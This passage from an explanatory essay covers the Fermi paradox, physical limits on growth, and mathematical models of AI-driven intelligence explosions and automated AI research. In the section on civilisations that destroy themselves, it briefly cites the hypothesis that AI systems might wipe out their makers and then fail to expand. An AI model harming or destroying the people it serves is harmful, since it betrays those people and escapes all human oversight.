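Older civilisations might also exist so far away that no sign of them has arrived. In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors modelled civilisations that appear at random, spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. They fitted the model to the timing of life's history on Earth and the absence of visible aliens. On their estimates, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

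The title of Scott Aaronson's blog post about the idea, *Once we can see them, it's too late*, gives the reason we wouldn't have noticed a fast-expanding civilisation. Its light would reach us only shortly before it did. Suppose one began expanding 100 million light years away. At half the speed of light, it would be visible from Earth for 100 million years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would last about a million years, and at 99.9% about 100,000. The faster civilisations expand, the less likely anyone is to see one before it arrives, so the absence of visible civilisations is weaker evidence against their existence.

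The AIpocalypse post rejects this solution because the Local Group, the galaxies around our own, contains over a trillion stars and is small enough that an expanding civilisation that arose there more than about 14 million years ago should have reached us. That is true, but it only shows that the Local Group hasn't produced one. If each civilisation ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies, most groups the size of the Local Group, which has about a hundred, will have produced none.

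A better objection appears in a LessWrong discussion, *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?* One participant proposed that every civilisation could go through an intelligence explosion and we would still see nothing, because we can exist only in a part of the universe that nobody has used up yet. Another replied that fast expansion would have filled most of the available space long ago, so most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have existed much earlier in the universe's history than we do.

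Hanson and his co-authors think humanity appeared early. Small stars live for trillions of years, so most of the time in which life could arise is still to come, and they argue that expanding civilisations explain why we didn't appear later. Whether they are right depends largely on whether planets around small stars can support life like ours, which nobody knows.

### Civilisations that stay small or turn inward

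Runaway growth might not be visible. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) proposes that artificial minds have largely replaced biological ones across the galaxy, have no interest in us, and use resources so efficiently that none of their communications reach us by accident.

In his transcension hypothesis, the futurist John Smart expects advanced civilisations to work at ever smaller and denser scales until they end up in something like a black hole, out of sight. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* traces the idea back to the Russian rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1932 predicted that humanity would reach a state of "perfect intelligence". If Smart is right, the civilisations that grew the most would be the hardest to detect, so not seeing any would be weak evidence against runaway growth.

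In *Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening* (2022), Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggest that rising growth rates could themselves explain why no alien civilisations are visible. Studies of cities find that output and energy use rise more than in proportion to population. Growth of that kind is hyperbolic, so a major innovation has to restart the process before it breaks down, and each innovation has to come sooner than the one before. In their account, once a whole planet behaves like one connected city, the interval between innovations becomes too short to keep up. The civilisation either collapses or recognises the danger and stops prioritising growth, and in both cases it never becomes visible. Their mechanism depends on planets obeying the same scaling as cities, which nobody has shown.

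All these proposals have to work in nearly every case. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) retell Hart's objection that a lack of interest in travel might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why they stayed at home in every later millennium, or why every other species did the same. They call overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy".

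Hanson also argues from natural selection that if even a few groups want to expand, their descendants will eventually outnumber everyone else's, whatever the majority prefers. Even people who spend their lives in virtual reality will want more matter and energy to run better computers. A civilisation could prevent expansion only with enough central control to stop anyone from leaving, which Hanson thinks would take at least a strong world government that regulated births, local economic growth and the spread of ideas. A single AI in control of a planet might manage this more easily, but either kind of control would explain the absence of visible aliens only if almost every civilisation used it this way.

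Expansion also needs very little growth. Wright and colleagues imagine a species whose ships travel at 30 kilometres a second, about as fast as present-day space probes, and can reach stars up to 33 light years away. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, and the technology never improves. Because stars move relative to one another, every colony keeps drifting past new stars, and the species fills the galaxy within 100 million to a billion years. Each planet's population and energy use could stay constant throughout. This is a serious problem for Haqq-Misra and Baum, since a civilisation that grows slowly or not at all would still have spread across the galaxy unless it chose not to send ships.

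It is less certain that we would have noticed such a civilisation. Any civilisation that uses a great deal of energy must give it off as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. The extreme case is a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and absorbs its light. A critic of the AIpocalypse post pointed out that the best catalogue of the Milky Way covers only about 1% of its stars, and that surveys have looked closely for this heat in only a small fraction of those. Dust around a star can look much the same in infrared. The post's author conceded that the critic might be right.

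The evidence is better for whole galaxies. Later in Wright's project, Griffith and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that gave off more than 85% of its starlight as heat. The search could have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light. The strongest evidence is still Hart's observation that no aliens have settled the solar system, which doesn't depend on telescopes.

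### Civilisations that destroy themselves

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, has suggested that advanced AI may be the Great Filter. In a paper discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), he suggests that technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years, which would leave them little time to settle other planets.

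Hanson had already answered this in a blog post about the filter, which the LessWrong discussion quotes: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An AI that destroyed its makers could keep growing without them. Garrett's explanation therefore works only if AI systems wipe out their makers and then almost always fail to expand.

The person who started the LessWrong discussion argued that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less likely it is that an expanding AI is the main danger, because if it were, the galaxy should contain many such AIs. But one participant noted that an intelligence explosion only makes the silence "more puzzling, not less", and that the silence is very puzzling even without one. The silence is therefore a weak objection to intelligence explosions in particular, since any other form of expansion raises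 the same puzzle.

Most disasters can explain the absence of visible alien civilisations only if they nearly always strike while a species still lives on one planet. Wright and colleagues point out that a self-sufficient colony on another planet protects a species against war or climate change on the first, and that colonies around other stars protect it against almost everything else.

Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, argues that growth itself leads to collapse. The richest member of a civilisation can invest the most, so that member's share of all resources approaches 100%. Storing everything in a single sphere takes the fewest resources to defend, but a sphere that keeps gaining mass eventually becomes a black hole. The argument is hard to believe, because anyone able to calculate the danger could store the excess elsewhere. Berezin replies that competition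 would force them to keep adding to the sphere anyway. He leaves open whether a civilisation made up of a single agent, such as a lone superintelligent AI, would avoid collapse.

### Steady growth would be just as visible

Even if none of these explanations works and the absence of visible alien civilisations shows that civilisations stop growing, it would not show that growth rates cannot rise.

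Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 2 × 10¹³ times as much, or about 44 doublings.

| How energy use grows | Years until it equals the Sun's output |
| --- | --- |
| Doubling every two weeks | 1.7 |
| Hyperbolic, starting at 2% a year (p = 2) | just under 50 |
| Steady 30% a year | 117 |
| Steady 2% a year | 1,550 |
| Steady 0.1% a year | 31,000 |
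| Steady 0.01% a year | 310,000 |

The times for the two fastest cases are certainly too short, because they ignore the time needed to build the collectors. But all these times are tiny compared with the billions of years by which planets differ in age. A civilisation one million years older than ours would already be using its star's full output if its energy use had grown steadily by more than about 0.003% a year. Growth that accelerates towards a singularity would reach that level about 1,500 years sooner than steady growth of 2% a year, a difference too small to notice in a search today.

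The absence of visible alien civilisations counts as much against ordinary exponential growth that lasts a few thousand years as it does against accelerating growth. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept this, since their argument covers all exponential growth. Anyone who uses this evidence only against AI, or only against a singularity, has to explain why steady exponential growth would have been harder to see.

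Hanson argued that even slow growth, sustained for a million years, would exceed the physical limits on computing in the observable universe. This is true at the rate he estimated for the farming era, about 0.08% a year, which would produce 1,100 doublings in that time, a factor of about 10³³¹. But the 0.001% a year he used for this claim is far too low, because it would produce only about a 22,000-fold increase.

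The speed of light makes the difference between steady and accelerating growth matter even less. Suppose a civilisation needs an amount of space proportional to its size and grows at a constant rate g. Its volume is then proportional to e^(gt), and its radius R to e^(gt/3), so the frontier moves at a speed of gR/3. This cannot exceed the speed of light c, which means that

R can be at most 3c/g.

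In 2002 Colin McInnes described a "light cage", the distance at which a civilisation would have to expand faster than light to keep growing at the same rate. At 2% growth a year, that distance is 150 light years. At 30% it is about 11 light years, and for an economy that doubled every two weeks it would be about a sixth of a light year, far short of the nearest star. McInnes thought that reaching the limit would lead either to collapse or to a deliberate halt. Wright and colleagues object that growth could slow down instead, and that colonies many light years apart don't share an economy that could collapse all at once.

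Once the speed of light limits a civilisation's expansion, its volume can grow only as the cube of time, or by 3/t a year, where t is the age of the expanding sphere in years. That is 0.3% a year after a thousand years and 0.003% after 100,000, roughly the time light takes to cross the Milky Way. So if a civilisation were large enough for us to see across the galaxy, its volume would now be growing by only a tiny percentage each year, even if its growth had once been explosive.

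The absence of visible alien civilisations can be evidence only against growth that continues until it is visible from other stars. Naudé calculates that boiling the Earth's oceans would take about 220,000 terawatts of waste heat, which is roughly 12,000 times present energy use but less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Energy use could rise 1,000-fold in ten years, transform human life and then level off, and an astronomer on a planet around another star with instruments like ours would see nothing unusual. A feedback loop in AI research that levelled off after a few years would be even harder to detect.

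### Limits on all long-run growth

Known physics gives a stronger reason than the absence of visible alien civilisations to expect present growth rates to end. The nearest physical limit is waste heat. Wright and colleagues note that humanity's energy supply has doubled in the past 30 years. If it kept doubling at that rate, in about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If that energy didn't come from sunlight, the planet would warm by around 50°C. Naudé calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the oceans would boil in about 414 years. If a superintelligence sped up growth, he estimates that this would take about 26 years, which would require energy use to double roughly every two years. Clean energy doesn't remove this limit, because all the energy people use ends up as heat, but moving industry into space would.

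Growth soon becomes impossible, even in space. *The future of growth* (2017), an essay by Magnus Vinding, cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach the Sun's output in about 1,350 years and the output of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500. The galaxy is 100,000 light years wide, so nobody could collect that energy in time. Fusion would not help, since after about 1,400 years any power source would have to produce more energy than the Sun.

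Computing has similar limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd found that if computer speeds doubled every two years, ordinary computers would reach the maximum speed physics allows for a one-kilogram machine in about 250 years. According to Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, no civilisation could keep up that pace for more than 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light.

Hanson applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. World output doubles about every 15 years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. After only 3,000 years, each atom would already have to support one person.

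This last argument is weaker than the others because economic output is measured by value, not by quantity of matter. People might come to prize some arrangement of atoms far more than today's goods. But even if one atom could somehow support a trillion people, growth could continue for only about another 600 years.

By Hanson's calculation, the economy can double only about 200 more times, and faster growth would bring it to that limit sooner. It would take 3,000 years at 15 years per doubling, and about 530 years at 30% growth a year. At one doubling every two weeks, only the atoms of the solar system would be within reach, so the economy would hit a lower limit in about six years. Hyperbolic growth is also possible, provided something stops it before it reaches the limit. These limits rule out both a literal singularity and perpetual exponential growth, but allow a long period in which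 the growth rate rises.

The Copernican assumption that we live at a typical time is a poor guide to what happens next. Vinding points out that a long-lived civilisation can grow at present rates for only a tiny part of its history. One that survived for a million years could do so for at most about 0.3% of that time. We are therefore living in an unusual period whether or not growth is about to accelerate.

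## Machines that shorten their own design cycle

Growth could accelerate for a long time before reaching physical limits. Most people who expect this acceleration now think AI systems will cause it by designing their own successors. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put the idea into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), long before such systems existed. He noted that the cost of computing power halved about every four years, and asked what would happen once machines did part of the research that lowered that cost.

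Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on AI researchers. Then

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c.

Money buys more AI researchers as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster as the number of researchers grows. (The 0.173 makes x double every four years when c is 1.) Combining the two equations gives

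dc/dt = 0.087 × (c² − 1) + R,

which turns into the p = 2 hyperbola once c is large. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much computing as the whole human community represents, c becomes infinite after a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth between 21 and 22. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore delays the infinity less than fivefold, because human researchers keep lowering the price in the meantime.

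Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the result to a century of discoveries, from relativity and the motor car to the digital computer, arriving in a single year.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, gives a simpler version of the loop in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI researchers run on the computers they improve, then doubling the speed of the computers doubles the speed of the researchers, who need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

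Doubling research speed might not halve the design time, because chipmakers have needed ever more people and money to keep computers improving. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time even if this feedback is much weaker.

### How little speed-up the loop needs

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), begins with the generous assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, but if computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, that speed becomes infinite at a definite date.

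Moravec thought the assumption was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Some advances do multiply one another. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a circuit that doubles the number of components on a chip together give a fourfold gain. To see when the infinity would disappear, he weakened the link between knowledge and speed step by step. The infinity remained when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, which happens if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. When total speed was proportional to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

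The boundary lies between those two cases, and Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) came much closer to it. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, which is always finite. Squaring the factor in brackets makes x infinite at t = 1.

Ord translates this into generations of machines. Suppose that the first generation needs two years to design the next one, and that faster machines need proportionally less time. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the total never exceeds 3.3 years. The exact boundary between these two outcomes is slightly above n, at n × log n × log log n and so on. Solomonoff's loop is far above that boundary, because speed doubles every generation. Its tenth generation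 is 512 times as fast as the first, compared with 100 times under n².

A loop that falls short of the boundary can still be fast. When speed rises in proportion to n, a million generations pass in about 29 years, and computers end up a million times as fast. This is steady exponential growth with a doubling time of about 1.4 years.

### When a continuous loop becomes infinite

All these results follow from one test. Suppose that A grows according to dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to climb from the starting value A₀ to infinity is

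t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. If the integral is itself infinite, A never does.

| f(A) | How A rises | Infinite at a definite date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Every doubling takes 0.69 units of time | No |
| A log A | Every squaring takes 0.69 units of time | No |
| A (log A)² | Every squaring takes half as long as the one before | Yes |
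| A² | Every doubling takes half as long as the one before | Yes |

Growth under A log A is extremely fast. A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, at equal intervals.

Such a function could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each gains a little from the others' work, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil used the same reasoning about networks. Ord considers this possible but thinks only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and a literal singularity. He thinks duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of that range.

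In Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), AI improves at a steady exponential rate until it matches the human engineers who build it, and then replaces them. Whether a singularity follows depends on how AI's growth rate is related to the engineer's intelligence. With one set of illustrative numbers, AI's intelligence becomes infinite about 2.2 years after it replaces the engineers. If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence instead, AI's intelligence never becomes infinite. Kendiukhov notes that we can't distinguish these cases from the present trend, because growth is exponential in both while people still do the engineering.

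The test also limits what measurements can show, because the integral depends on f at every level of A up to infinity, including levels that nobody has reached. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is about 1,300-fold in a year, but A would stay finite at every date. In the power-law family, by contrast, a rising growth rate means that A follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date.

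### Feedback in rounds

In equations like these, progress immediately speeds up further progress, but real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl builds up in steps, though people hardly notice them. In AI research, the steps can last months or years, because a new model can't help with research until someone has built it.

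In a loop whose rounds each take one unit of time, A rises by f(A) once per round. With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same f reaches infinity after one unit of time, when the loop has only reached 2. The loop then grows double-exponentially but never becomes infinite, however strong the feedback, because only a finite number of finite steps happen before any given date.

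The doubling time in this loop still shrinks towards zero, from one round to about 0.63 of a round, then 0.36 and 0.18, but as with any double exponential, that isn't enough to produce a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that A becomes infinite at a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

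- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- A passes every finite level if the rounds go on for ever.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If A has a limit, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that limit. If the generation times have a finite total and A has no limit, infinitely many rounds happen by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

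Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In one loop, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits in just over two years. But A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the total time for all the rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no limit.

In another loop, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total, and A is infinite by then. But if A starts at 1, it reaches only 20 after 17 years and 100 million rounds, and only about 1,050 by one day before the end. By any practical standard, the loop that explodes is the one in which A never becomes infinite. Whether a literal singularity occurs depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds get shorter.

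The same reasoning applies to human population growth. Sandberg cites work by Kapitza that removed the infinity from the hyperbolic population curve by accounting for the limits of human reproduction.

### Solomonoff's loop with a shortest possible round

A round of AI research very likely has some minimum duration. Suppose Ord's version of Solomonoff's loop runs as before, but no round can take less than three months.

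| Year | Doubling every two years | Rounds that halve for ever | Rounds that halve down to three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 4.75 | 5.2 | – | 256 |
| 5.75 | 7.3 | – | 4,096 |

The first four rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so computers are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years. Every later round also takes three months and doubles the speed, so speed grows steadily at 16-fold a year. The growth rate rises eightfold and then stays constant.

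A curve that reaches infinity at year 4 would have fitted the first 3.75 years perfectly. It would have correctly predicted very rapid progress around year 4, although the infinity was never going to happen. The final shape resembles one of Hanson's transitions between economic eras, in which growth moves from one steady rate to a much higher one.

How fast growth ends up depends on the shortest round and on how much each round achieves.

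| Shortest round | Growth in a year if each round doubles A | Growth in a year if each round adds 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Three months | 16-fold | 1.5-fold |
| One month | 4,096-fold | 3.1-fold |
| One week | 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold | 142-fold |

A minimum round of a month would therefore rule out a literal singularity while leaving room for growth that most people would call explosive.

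### A fixed delay

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model without rounds. The model starts from the standard equation for automated software research, in which AI systems do all the research. Its behaviour depends on the returns ratio r, which compares the returns to extra research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Without a delay, the solution becomes infinite at a definite date whenever r is above 1.

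Li and her co-authors then assumed that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay D, because companies have to train and deploy a new system first. They proved that A then never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r and however short the delay. During the first stretch of length D, the workforce depends only on systems that already existed at the start, so A can rise by only a finite amount. The workforce in the next stretch depends only on systems that existed by the end of the first, so the rise is again finite, and so on. The same result holds when ideas arrive at random.

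For illustration, they used r = 1.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Without any delay, A becomes infinite after about 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, A stays finite, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had improved 100-fold would reach about 10,000-fold in roughly six months and 100 million-fold roughly six months after that.

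So a delay doesn't necessarily produce steady growth. In Solomonoff's loop, every round doubles the speed of computers, so the growth rate stops rising once the rounds stop getting shorter. In the model with r above 1, each stretch brings a larger proportional gain than the one before, so the growth rate keeps rising without limit. Ord considers this the normal result when proportional gains rise from round to round but the rounds can't become arbitrarily short. Growth is then superexponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

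The proof covers only systems in which the delay applies to all the feedback. A second, instant feedback loop could let growth reach infinity in finite time again, though nobody has suggested a loop in AI research that is instant.

### Ceilings and phases

Capability may also have a ceiling. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, although people who discuss such explosions often assume it would continue until then. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Intelligence may also depend on resources, which are limited in a solar system with one star.

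Present technology has nearer limits. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computing power far less well than some other design would. Training data might also run short, especially on things that nobody writes down. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow an explosion without stopping it, because much software progress consists of getting the same capability from less data. To advance beyond the human level, AI systems would have to produce better data than people have made. They can already do this in some areas through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward.

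There may also be limits on the speed of growth. If A can rise by only a certain amount each year, its curve straightens into a line. If it can rise by only a certain percentage, the curve settles into an exponential. A shortest possible round sets a limit of the second kind when each round improves A by a fixed proportion, and Ord finds that combination quite plausible. An intelligence explosion would then have four phases:

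1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research, the generation time falls, and growth is superexponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and A grows exponentially at a machine pace.
4. A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

The growth rate rises only in phase 2, and it rises more slowly towards the end of that phase, as rounds get harder to shorten. A hyperbola that fits the early part of the phase will therefore stop fitting before the phase ends.

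Phase 3 could be short. If the ceiling were a thousand times the level at which the phase began, capability would double about ten times before reaching it. That would take two and a half years with three-month rounds, or ten weeks with weekly ones. On this account, growth would be exponential for most of the increase in capability, but people might experience it as a single leap.

The danger doesn't depend on getting through all these phases, or on a growth rate that keeps rising. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, so that the curve A(t) becomes A(10t). An exponential curve would remain exponential, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

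Ord thinks this could be dangerously fast, for three reasons. Work that makes AI more capable would probably speed up more than safety research, careful deliberation within companies, or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between one system and the next would leave people less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful AI. A company with a six-month lead would be five years ahead in human terms, making it more likely that one company ends up far ahead of the rest.

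### How short could a generation become?

The loops in AI research run at very different speeds. Ord estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds.

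The fastest loops are the least promising source of runaway growth. An AI system could redesign its scaffold, the software around its model, thousands of times a day, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. The fast loops would need regular improvements from the slower ones to keep going.

According to Epoch AI, training runs for notable models have become about 20% longer each year since 2010, which works against an explosion. Companies have used better chips and algorithms to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. The final run is also only part of developing each generation of models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

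But the past trend doesn't show that training must stay slow. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer at a date that depends on progress in hardware and software. A company that wants the best model by a certain day can start early with today's tools or wait for better ones. If the tools improve at a continuous growth rate g, and a run keeps the tools it started with, the best length for the run is 1/g years. Tools that improve 2.7-fold a year make a one-year run best. If the continuous growth rate were ten times higher, the best run would last about five weeks. Faster progress would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their runs, which would speed up the feedback loop.

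Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI researchers might keep shortening experiments and training runs, since better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past. Ord agrees that this could produce a literal singularity if it continued forever, but he expects the time needed to train a model to reach a minimum.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much training time would slow such an explosion. It assumes that progress would accelerate if training took no time. In its spreadsheet model, a first training run of 100 days makes the explosion take about three times as long, and a run of 30 days about twice as long. Unless the other assumptions are extreme, the explosion lasts more than ten months with the 100-day run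 and more than seven with the 30-day run. Retraining delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. This is compatible with Ord's theorem, which rules out an infinite value when rounds have a minimum length but still allows growth to speed up a great deal.

The model shows only how much training time would slow an explosion that was already going to happen, not how long the experiments would take. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and some questions about large models may be answerable only by training one. More AI researchers could think of better experiments, or learn more from small ones, but they couldn't run an experiment until they had the results it depends on.

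Chips are even harder to speed up. Solomonoff's loop needs faster computers in every round, and making an advanced chip takes months after engineers have finished the design. A new manufacturing method can take many years. If each hardware round took at least a year, the loop that starts with a two-year doubling would reach that minimum on the second round and double once a year from then on, only twice its original growth rate.

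Software can be improved without building a new factory for each round. Forethought describes three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, and the classic one is the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. If this loop could run in monthly rounds and each round doubled A, A would grow at a steady 4,096-fold a year. Whether the gains could stay that large depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, not on how fast the rounds go.

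## Automated AI research and diminishing returns

Developers can improve software in short rounds, but this doesn't help much if each round achieves less than the last. Economists have studied this problem for decades, because most research gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries. Studies of automated AI research usually use a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. They examine whether AI systems could add research effort fast enough to offset the growing difficulty.

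### The standard model

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the standard model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A shows what determines the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β.

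The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because many duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve.

With a fixed group, growth therefore slows whenever β is above zero. It stays steady only if research effort rises fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty, which gives

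growth rate of A = r × growth rate of E, where r = λ/β.

The returns ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles, over the long run, each time research effort doubles.

Automation changes where the effort comes from. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

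dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β).

This is the power-law family again, with feedback exponent p = 1 + λ − β. If r is above 1, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite in finite time. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

The r of 1.39 that Li and colleagues used for illustration comes from λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. When software doubles in quality, twice as many AI researchers make 2^1.40 = 2.64 times as much progress per month, but the next doubling requires 2^1.01 = 2.01 times as much progress. Each doubling therefore takes 2.01/2.64, or 76%, as long as the one before. With an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the doublings take 3.9 months, 3.0, 2.3 and so on, which add up to about 17 months.

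That date illustrates the equation and is not a forecast. It assumes that the generation time can shrink to zero. A small change in r moves the date a long way or removes it. In the table below, every row has β = 1.01 and starts at the same growth rate.

| r | A after 12 months | A after 24 months | Infinite after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 4.3-fold | 12-fold | never |
| 1 | 6.3-fold | 40-fold | never |
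| 1.07 | 7.2-fold | 73-fold | 7.7 years |
| 1.39 | 26-fold | – | 17 months |
| 2 | – | – | 6 months |

When Li and her co-authors let ideas arrive at random, the time their model took to reach infinity varied, and it varied more when each idea was larger. In nine cases out of ten, it took 15.5 to 17.9 months if each idea improved software by 1%, and 7 to 57 months if each improved it tenfold.

Companies could also direct some effort elsewhere, for example to safety research. In this model, moving half of all effort away from capability delays the infinity from 17 months to about 44 but does not prevent it, because the exponent stays the same. To prevent it, companies would have to keep moving more effort away from capability as software improved. With r at 1.39, only about 15% of effort could still go toward capability by the time software was a thousand times better.

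### Measuring r

The figures 1.40 and 1.01 come from the supplementary materials of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a working paper that Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published at Cambridge in September 2026. Chan and colleagues treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down. According to Li and colleagues, their work builds on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote the 2025 Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

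A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) caps λ at 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. One possible explanation for the higher figure is that researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers, so some of the gains attributed to people came from chips.

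This is hard to settle because the ratio r can be estimated from growth data much more directly than λ and β can separately. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the infinity would come after 23 months instead of 17. But if λ were 1 and β were still 1.01, r would be 0.99 and growth would not accelerate.

The ratio can be estimated from the growth rates of research effort and software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. The staff of leading AI companies and their computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so research effort has probably tripled too. Estimates of how fast software has improved vary much more.

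| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All software improvements, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All software improvements, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts r exactly at the threshold of 1. The calculation is reliable only if progress has been steady, and they warn that estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain. So the historical record does not show whether r is above or below 1.

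### Harder ideas

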